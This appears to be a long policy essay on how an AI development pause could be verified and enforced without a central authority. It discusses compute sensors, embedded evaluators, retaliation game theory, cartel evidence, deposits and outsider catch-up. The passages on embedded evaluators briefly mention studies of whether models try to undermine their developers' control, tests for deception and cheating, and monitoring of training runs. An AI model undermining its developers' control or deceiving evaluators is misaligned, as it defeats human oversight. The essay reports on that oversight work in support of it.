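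Sensors are less intrusive. A chip's power consumption varies with its work, so a meter outside the chip might distinguish training from serving customers without revealing any code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a trial of this idea on an Nvidia H200, a chip made for AI. The recordings, taken at ten million readings a second, cover training, serving and work unrelated to AI. In some of them, the chip was training but was declared as serving. This is the right kind of test for a pause, but a data centre contains thousands of chips, and a state determined to cheat would try to mislead the sensors. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by power use would be difficult against such an opponent, but that it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what honest work looked like.

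*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another option, which is to fingerprint the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a piece of data. It does not disclose the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it matches. A developer could hand over fingerprints during the pause and later reveal only the data that inspectors chose to examine. This would give inspectors evidence of how the developer used its chips, but they would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

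Devices attached to chips could provide more detail. One proposal pairs each AI chip with a secure processor that can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Security features built into the chips would offer the clearest view, but both sides would have to trust the chips' manufacturer and might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

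Inspectors could also make forbidden work impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips training a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. If inspectors let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restricted their connection to everything else, the groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, although inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

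The limit would do little to stop AI systems from doing AI research, because a model writing code for a researcher looks much like a model writing code for a customer. To check a ban on such research, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model and monitor it. This would be easier if strong security kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) inside one data centre. The checks are therefore best suited to a pause on large training runs, even though many people who want a pause are most worried about recursive self-improvement.

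Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that, until research had advanced much further, a determined state could get around the technical layers. Rival companies under one government are probably easier to check, since each has fewer resources than a state and the government can demand access.

### People who would know

A large secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. With 50 people it is 64%, and with 10 it is 18%. Whoever ran the project would choose loyal people, so the real chances could be much lower. For this reason, Baker and colleagues do not know how effective whistleblower programmes would be, though they rate them as relatively simple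 and ready to use.

One proposal is to create narrow, private channels through which employees could report violations of the agreement without publishing their company's other secrets. Inspectors would also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Better lie detection might help, but employers and governments could abuse it.

Whistleblowing probably becomes less reliable as AI systems take over more of the work, because a secret project then needs fewer people. Claude already wrote most of Anthropic's code in 2026. As a partial remedy, Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 with a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Developers would also need to check that a rival had not removed the refusal.

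National intelligence agencies can look for violations of a pause without the other side's permission. But their findings are hard to share, because evidence detailed enough to convince others may reveal how the agency obtained it. Companies have no such agencies. Anthropic, for example, would have to rely on the American government for intelligence about a Chinese developer, and could hardly expect the same help against OpenAI.

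### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such tests would be even less useful during a pause, because a secret training run might never produce a public model.

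In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team of evaluators from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

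METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models suggests how rivals could check one another. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Despite the redactions, it could freely state its main conclusions about risk and publicly disagree with Anthropic.

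OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. They work on different things:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
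- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will report what they asked for and what they got. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce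 says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics soon pointed out that the assessors got less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds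 Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to admit them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

The leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

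### Whether rivals could rely on these evaluators

Anthropic has given its evaluators the wider access, but the harshest criticism concerns METR's role there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

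METR responds to part of this on its website. It has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for evaluations and its own research. It promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. These policies address the worry about money better than the worry about friendships, and they do not address authority.

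The staff shortage would matter more in a pause. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and assigning a team of six to each of the seven developers named in the employees' pledge would take 42 people. Evaluators may also lack knowledge, since *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of evaluation and about evaluators' independence.

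The main problem with Anthropic's other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture, is its financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says no such system exists yet. A rival has good reason to doubt an evaluator that would lose a large customer by reporting a violation. Rivals could fix this fairly cheaply by paying into a common fund that appointed the evaluators for all of them.

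Even a perfectly honest evaluator can reassure a rival only about what it may examine and report. OpenAI's initial assessments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, not whether training has stopped. METR could examine OpenAI's largest run in great detail without learning whether there was another one. Transluce could discover a forbidden model and be unable to publish anything about it, since the model would be internal-only. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms may suit a safety assessment, but an evaluator checking a pause would need different ones:

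- access to a full list of the developer's chips and of the work they do
- freedom to choose which work to inspect and which employees to question
- a right to warn the other developers within days, without the host's permission
- a contract that the host cannot end while the pause lasts

The right to give a warning is the easiest to add and could make a big difference. Transluce's published terms provide for one report at the end, and complaints go to OpenAI's executives and board committee. An evaluator could instead confirm every week that it had seen everything it asked for and had found no violation. If a confirmation did not arrive, rivals would know within a week that something was wrong, even if the evaluator was not allowed to explain.

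Using the same evaluator for every developer would also help. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company can judge from its own experience how thorough METR is. METR came closer to being a shared auditor in an earlier exercise, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about their progress. METR wrote each developer a private report, let them decide which of their secrets it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all of them. It designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of waiting for new releases, as a pause would also require. The developers took part voluntarily, though, and could decline the next round.

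### Inspection that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection often prevents agreements that both sides would otherwise want. Inspectors must see enough to convince one side that the other is complying, but if they see too much, the first side could use what it learns to gain an advantage. The two sides reach no agreement when the least inspection that would reassure one is more than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

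Military inspections can show an enemy where to strike, but AI developers have more to fear from copying. A rival that learned how Anthropic trains its models could use the same methods, and a thief who obtained the weights would have the finished model. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report because it feared such copying.

A complete stop can be verified with less disclosure than a speed limit. A developer has to reveal how capable its unreleased models are, and perhaps what made them better, to show that it is improving no faster than an agreed rate. If it has stopped, it may only have to prove that it has done no training run above a certain size since a certain date, which an evaluator can confirm without disclosing any methods. Exceptions to the pause make verification harder. If developers may continue safety research on large models, somebody has to look at the research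 closely enough to decide whether it is really about safety.

Technology could ease the trade-off. Sealed devices that both sides had examined could check a developer's work and tell rivals only whether it complied, without showing them the work itself. But if someone broke into a device that could read everything, the leak would be serious. Baker and colleagues also warn that such systems could concentrate power in whoever controls them, particularly if the systems can shut chips down as well as observe them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

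Leading developers also have more to lose from mutual inspection. If a leader and a laggard open their data centres to each other on identical terms, the laggard learns more that is useful to it. It couldn't apply this knowledge while it kept to the pause, but it would start from a better position when work resumed. A leader therefore has good reason to insist on evaluators who report only whether developers have complied. A laggard may ask for broader transparency to gain this knowledge, but say that it needs reassurance.

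## How to answer a breach without a court

Evaluators and inspectors can report a breach of the pause, but they can't punish the developer. Without a court, the punishment has to come from the other developers, from a penalty the developers all arranged beforehand, or from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

A penalty deters cheating if the loss it causes, discounted for delay and multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a developer, its rivals have a 50% chance of catching it, and it gives a later penalty 80% of the weight it would give an immediate one. The penalty must then exceed 25, because 25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10. Taking back only the gain would not deter the developer, because it would be no worse off if caught and would keep the gain if not.

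The developer must also believe that its rivals will carry out the threat. Punishing a cheater often hurts the punisher too, and if it would hurt the rivals badly, the developer may doubt that they will do it.

### Resuming the race

The simplest threat is that if anyone cheats, everyone goes back to racing for good. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing relies on this kind of threat. Suppose developers receive the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month: 6 each while both pause, 5 each while both race, and 7 for a developer that races while its rival pauses. Compared with pausing, a developer that cheats gains 1 a month until its rival finds out, and loses 1 a month from then on. If it values each month at 90% of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off if the rival finds out within six months, but better off if the rival takes seven.

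The injured developer would probably carry out this threat, at least at first. While the cheater races, the injured developer gets 5 by racing and only 3 by pausing. But if the cheater stops and proposes a fresh start, both can return to 6 a month, so the injured developer has reason to forgive. A cheater that expects to be forgiven is less deterred by the threat. Permanent racing also brings back the danger for everybody, including developers that kept their word. The threat is useless if the response window closes before anyone notices the breach.

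Tit-for-tat is a milder rule, under which each developer does whatever the other did the previous month. A developer that cheats for one month and then returns to the pause gains 1, but gets 3 instead of 6 the next month, while its rival takes a turn at racing. The rival gets 7 that month, so it has no reason to avoid punishing and may even look for an excuse to punish. The rule also works only if the cheater keeps pausing during its punishment and does not respond with another month of racing.

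Developers could also scale their response to the severity of the breach. They might answer a small breach by demanding an explanation and an inspection, answer a larger one by doing as much forbidden work as the cheater did, and end the agreement only if the cheating continued. Threats of small responses are more believable because carrying them out does less harm to the punisher. However, catching up with a cheater only removes its advantage, which is too weak a penalty if many breaches go undetected. It also makes the most capable models more capable, which the pause was meant to prevent. A safer penalty would be to make the cheater delete the model and wait longer than the others to resume development when the pause ends. The cheater would have to accept this penalty, so the others would still need the threat of resuming development themselves.

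### How false accusations unravel a pause

Strict retaliation works badly when accusations can be wrong. Suppose two honest developers monitor each other, and each has a 5% chance every month of wrongly reporting a breach. If one report ends the pause for good, the chance that the pause lasts a year is 0.95²⁴, or 29%.

Strict tit-for-tat does no better in the long run. After one false report of racing, the developer that receives it races for a month while the other pauses. The other then retaliates while the first pauses, and so on. If another false report of racing arrives while they are alternating, both race in the same month. Each then receives an accurate report that the other is racing, so both continue.

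Ignoring some reports can end the feud. In the table below, each developer ignores a fixed share of the reports it receives, chosen at random, and answers the rest with one month of racing. The monitors never miss a real breach, and the monthly payoffs are the same as before.

| Share of reports ignored | Months in which each developer pauses, in the long run | Average payoff if both follow the rule | Average payoff from racing every month against the rule |
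|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 69% | 5.48 | 5.20 |
| 30% | 90% | 5.80 | 5.60 |
| 60% | 97% | 5.94 | 6.20 |

In this example, ignoring 30% of reports keeps both developers paused nine months in ten and still leaves a constant cheater worse off, but ignoring 60% makes cheating advantageous. If developers care as much about later months as about the present one, they can ignore up to about 44% of reports before cheating becomes the better choice.

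Waiting for a second report before retaliating is a more natural rule than choosing at random which breaches to forgive, which would be hard to defend to a board of directors. If the errors are independent, requiring reports in two consecutive months raises the chance of a year without needless retaliation from 29% to 95%. The rule also gives a real cheater an extra month, which does little harm if the response window is long but a great deal if it is short.

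### A race in the laboratory

People seem to answer risky behaviour in kind even when nobody has told them to. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The winner got 100 units, which the two shared if they tied.

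Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback, in which a participant who had won or tied lost everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe. It reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had chosen Unsafe in every round.

The two main preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum setback risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The first result may be partly because, in a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize and carried a setback risk of only 10% even in the highest-risk group.

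The researchers then explored what did predict the choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their opponents. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. There was weaker evidence that participants who were behind took more risks. When both had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one full version of the analysis, but the effect was not statistically significant in the other. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing it again.

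Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. The game also differs from a pause in two ways. Each player's risk was private, so one player's recklessness could not cause a disaster for both, and everybody saw every move immediately. Still, if developers behave at all like the participants, one breach could lead to others even without a formal threat of retaliation, and a pause agreement would have to limit retaliation as well as provide for it.

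### Price wars between cartel members

Cartels provide evidence from real companies with much more at stake. Their members agree to keep prices high, and each can profit by secretly selling for less. Most modern cartels are illegal, so no court will enforce the agreement.

Stigler (1964) argued that price-fixing agreements are fragile because members can hide their price cuts. A company that loses customers can't easily tell whether a rival is undercutting it or it has just been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the company to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. If a gambler using a fair die loses 30% of rounds on average, they will still lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8% of the time, and at least 40 out of 100 about 2% of the time. Losing 400 out of 1,000 would leave no real doubt that the die is loaded, but by then the gambler would have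 lost a lot of money. An AI developer that waits for equally strong evidence of a breach may be too late to respond.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel might survive when companies can see the market price but not how much each rival sells. In the model, companies cooperate until the price falls below a certain level, fight a price war for a while, and then cooperate again. Nobody cheats, because cheating would make a price war more likely. Price wars still happen when demand is unexpectedly weak. The companies have to fight them even though no one is to blame, because cheating would become profitable if they excused every low price.

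The standard test case is the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Its consultant, Albert Fink, collected detailed figures on each railway's shipments. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined 328 weeks between 1880 and 1886 and rejected the hypothesis that changes in cost and demand alone explained the prices. The railways had apparently switched between cooperating and competing. Lee and Porter (1984) also found that cooperation sometimes broke down, and that prices fell significantly when it did.

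Porter estimates that the cartel was stable in 246 of the 328 weeks and spent the other quarter of the time in price wars. Press reports from the period suggest only 203 stable weeks, according to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013), which traces the breakdowns to unexpected movements in New York grain prices. That explanation fits the theory that price wars follow bad luck.

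Ellison (1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory in the same records, but the fit is not perfect. According to Ellison's later summary in *Dynamic Competition* (2022), the events that seemed to set off price wars did not do so reliably enough to deter cheating, and there were signs of secret price cuts. Ellison suggests that the cartel may have been badly designed, or that the records may misdate some of the wars.

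Breaking down a quarter of the time would be much worse for an AI pause than for a railway cartel. Railways could end a price war by raising their prices again, but AI developers that raced for three months would keep what they had learned, so the next pause would start from more dangerous models.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys several collections of cartel cases, in which the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, and a few lasted for decades. They failed less often because of cheating than because outsiders entered the market or members could not agree on how to adjust the bargain when conditions changed.

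*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Antitrust authorities helped end almost 80% of them, sometimes because a member confessed in return for leniency. Only six ended mainly because of cheating. In many others, some cheating went on for years, and members tolerated it or punished it lightly.

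These figures probably make cartels look more durable than they are, since a cartel that fell apart after a few weeks would seldom have been noticed. A cartel is also easier to sustain than a pause in one respect, because its members earn more money while they cooperate, whereas a developer that pauses gives up money for safety, which won't appear in its accounts.

The most useful finding for a pause is that cartels were less likely to collapse of their own accord if they had rules requiring members that sold too much to compensate the others. Cartels that used punishment were more likely to collapse this way. About a third of the cartels had compensation rules. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer ahead of its quota had to slow its sales, and if it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. Only 19% of the cartels are known to have punished anyone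 after the fact. The punishments may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel whose members have to punish one another is already in trouble.

An AI developer that exceeded a compute limit, by accident or otherwise, could compensate the others by giving them chip time equal to the excess for permitted work. Nobody would have to prove bad faith, and a developer could admit a mistake without ending the pause.

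Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels were more likely to break up if a member's income did not cover the interest on its debts. Such a company needs money now and cares little about a penalty next year. A pause might therefore be at greatest risk from a developer that is running out of cash, even if it has a lot to lose in the long run.

### Deposits

Each developer could deposit money with a third party in advance and forfeit it by breaching the pause. This avoids the main weakness of retaliation, because taking the money does not harm the punishers or require anyone to restart dangerous work.

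The deposits would have to be huge. Suppose cheating would add 1%, or $9.65 billion, to Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $19.3 billion to deter cheating, even before allowing for delay. If an honest developer had a 5% chance each year of losing the deposit through a false accusation, joining the pause would cost it almost $1 billion a year on average.

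If a forfeited deposit goes to the cheater's rivals, they will gladly enforce the penalty, but they will also profit from accusing an innocent developer. If it goes to charity, they can't profit from the deposit, but they have less reason to spend money on finding breaches. In either case, somebody other than the accuser should decide whether a breach took place, as joint commissions do for some ceasefires.

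Developers could deposit chips instead of money, by keeping some of their chips in a data centre whose operator was authorised to switch them off after a breach. Losing the chips would slow the cheater down directly, while losing money might not if investors were eager to replace it. The deposit would have to include enough chips that the developer could not simply carry on with the rest.

### Shared ownership

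If developers owned shares in one another, cheating would hurt the cheater's own investments. Suppose each developer in the prisoner's dilemma above receives 30% of the other's payoff. A developer that cheats while its rival keeps the pause gets 70% of its own 7 plus 30% of the rival's 3, or 5.8, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping the pause too.

Any stake above 25% turns the game into a stag hunt, in which a developer does best to pause if it expects its rival to pause. If it expects its rival to cheat, it should still cheat unless the stakes are above 50%. At 30%, for example, it gets 4.2 if it pauses while its rival races and 5 if both race.

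Shared profits work without anyone detecting a breach, making an accusation or carrying out a threat, so false alarms do no harm. But the shareholdings would have to be very large, and companies that own so much of each other have less reason to compete on anything, which raises antitrust problems. The developers would also need to stop one another from selling the shares just before cheating. A developer with a decisive lead might not honour its rivals' shares, and a government that wanted military superiority would not be deterred by investment losses.

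### Staff, customers and suppliers

Outsiders could punish a cheater too, but most of them would lose something by doing so. Employees who resigned in protest could slow the work considerably, and those who understood what was going on would have the best reason to leave. But they would give up their pay, and a secret project's staff would probably be too loyal to object. Customers are even less dependable, because a developer that has cheated successfully probably has better models than anyone else, and customers would have to accept a worse product to punish it.

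Suppliers have more power. A chipmaker could limit a cheater's growth by refusing to sell to it, and few companies could replace the missing chips. But the chips already in the cheater's data centres would keep working, so the penalty would take effect slowly. The chipmaker would also lose a large customer, so it probably would not act unless its other customers or a government pressed it to. Cartels have tried similar measures. For example, Levenstein and Suslow mention that Mitsubishi cut off supplies of thermal fax paper to companies that would not sell it at the recommended price. But Mitsubishi had a direct interest in that price, whereas a chipmaker sells more when developers race.

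### Threatening a rival's data centres

States have the harsher option of threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would respond first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommend making it more stable by clarifying how each side would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. The threat works even against a state that never signed an agreement, and it destroys the gain from cheating instead of trying to outweigh it. But the attacker must find the project in time, and developers can hide, spread out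 or fortify their machines. Destroying a data centre also leaves the cheater's methods and staff intact, along with any copies of its models elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a state would strike a nuclear power over a training run that might be harmless, since the response could be a war as bad as the disaster it wanted to prevent. The threat may deter nobody if states would not carry it out, but if they would, one false alarm could start that war. Companies cannot lawfully make such a threat, so it could support a pause between the United States and China but not one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

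## Developers outside the agreement

Most of these penalties work only on developers that signed the agreement. A developer that never joined has no deposit to lose and breaks no promise by carrying on. France, for example, was not part of the nuclear testing halt of 1958 to 1961 and tested its first atomic bomb during it. A pause among the leaders also improves an outsider's position, because customers and engineers may move to it. If the paused developers buy fewer chips, the outsider can get more of them at a lower price. Climate economists call this kind of effect leakage, because some of the emissions that one country cuts reappear in another.

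The cost of reaching the frontier also falls during a pause. If training efficiency triples every year, a run that costs $900 million when the pause begins costs $300 million a year later and $100 million a year after that. Companies that could never have kept up if the frontier had continued to advance might then be able to reach it.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models, and nobody can recall them. If one of these developers caught up with the paused leaders and released its model, thousands of people could build on a frontier model, most of them working on too small a scale for the parties to an agreement to notice. An agreement would therefore have to cover the developer before the release.

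### How fast a follower catches up

How long this takes depends on how followers make progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts while a follower continues. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader developed. This knowledge could come from published papers, staff who change jobs or the leader's released models. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

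If the follower's own research closes *a* units of the gap each month and diffusion closes a share δ of what remains, the follower closes an initial gap G in ln(1 + δG/*a*)/δ months. Suppose the follower is six months behind at its present rate of progress and gets 80% of that progress from diffusion. If one unit is a month of progress at that rate, G is 6, *a* is 0.2 and δ is 0.133, and the formula gives 12 months. The follower closes about 4.1 of the 6 units in the first six months and the other 1.9 in the next six.

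Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. For a follower six months behind, it gives these times:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |

The 12 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calculated the 81% as the amount of diffusion it would imply. Gan measured neither figure. Under Amodei's rule, companies in democracies would slow down only by as much as their lead. In the scenario, the leader could halt for twice as long as that rule allows. Without diffusion, the two limits are the same.

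Estimates of the real gap vary. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the figure roughly applies to open-weight models too. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that by September, Chinese models were as capable as advanced American ones on some measures. By the simple formula, a follower seven months behind would need about 14 months to catch a halted leader if diffusion supplied 80% of the follower's progress, and just under ten months if it supplied half.

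Public tests compare released models, so they understate the lead of a developer that keeps its best models to itself. But a pause could speed up diffusion if engineers took their methods from a paused developer to one that was still hiring. Gan's formula does not account for this.

### When the leader slows down alone

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's scenario this takes very little compute, because the follower has much less compute than the leader and diffusion stops once the follower catches up. The leader normally spends half its compute on making models more capable, but about 0.86% would be enough to stay ahead. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute going to safety research, the leader loses its lead after about 20 months.

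Even if the leader stays ahead, the follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe. Gan compares several policies over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if the follower never slows down. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to stop the other. In the last column, the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too.

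| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for the first 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lets only older models help with research | 87% | 97% |

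These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a leader racing with no rival has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for prediction. For the leader alone, the last two policies lower that chance to 65% and 68%. But if a follower is racing and the danger ends once the first developer finishes, both policies make the world more dangerous than an open race would. They delay the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety research. The last policy resembles Amodei's proposal in November to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help develop the next one.

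The final column is more worrying for a pause without a central authority. A 12-month pause by the leader alone barely reduces the risk unless somebody eventually stops the outsider or the outsider becomes safer. Gan finds that the 94% would fall to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress. The leader could encourage this without any agreement by publishing its safety research, although some of that research might also help the follower build more capable models.

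### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Countries that stay out of a pollution treaty also benefit when its members cut pollution, without having to cut their own. No government can force countries to stay in a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett looked for coalitions that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. These coalitions tend to be small when cooperation would bring large gains.

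In a simplified example with ten developers, each developer that pauses loses 10 units, but its pause benefits all ten, including itself. Members of a coalition pause only if it is big enough for them to gain by pausing together.

| Benefit to each developer from each pause | Stable coalition | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain each if all ten paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5 |
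| 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 50 |

When each member's pause gives every developer a benefit of 3, four members each give up 10 and receive 12. If one left, the other three would receive only 9, so they would resume work and the one that left would lose its gain of 2. A fifth developer would gain 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out. When the benefit is 6, two members are enough to make pausing worthwhile. A third could leave safely because the other two would still benefit from pausing and could not credibly threaten to resume work. A more valuable pause therefore needs fewer members to be worth continuing, which makes it safer for any others to leave.

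The danger from AI may not be the sum of each developer's contribution. If one of ten developers could cause a catastrophe by racing alone, a pause by the other nine would achieve little, and the last holdout would have a strong reason to join. That makes the problem more like a stag hunt. But a developer far behind the frontier may pose little danger for the first year of a pause, so it can benefit from the others' pause until it has nearly caught up.

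### What the Montreal Protocol changed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided Barrett's trap. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, partly because it required members to ban trade with nonmembers in the controlled chemicals and in some products containing them. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals, but it lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined.

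In the example with a benefit of 3, an outsider that joins an active coalition loses 10 and gains 3, for a net loss of 7. Suppose each member stops trading with outsiders, and each ban reduces an outsider's payoff by 1. An outsider is then better off joining once eight others have joined, but better off staying out if there are fewer than seven members. An agreement that relies on trade bans therefore needs a minimum level of participation. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled.

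Members had a selfish reason to enforce the bans, which protected their own industries from cheap imports made with the old chemicals. To encourage developing countries to join, the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover their added costs, after which China and India joined. Chemical companies soon found substitutes, and nobody expected refrigerants to provide a military advantage. AI developers would be giving up much more, so they would need stronger incentives.

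### Chips, cloud services and markets

Restricting access to chips would slow down a developer outside the agreement. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and halving diffusion, for example through better security, adds 2.9 months. Gan doesn't estimate how much either would cost.

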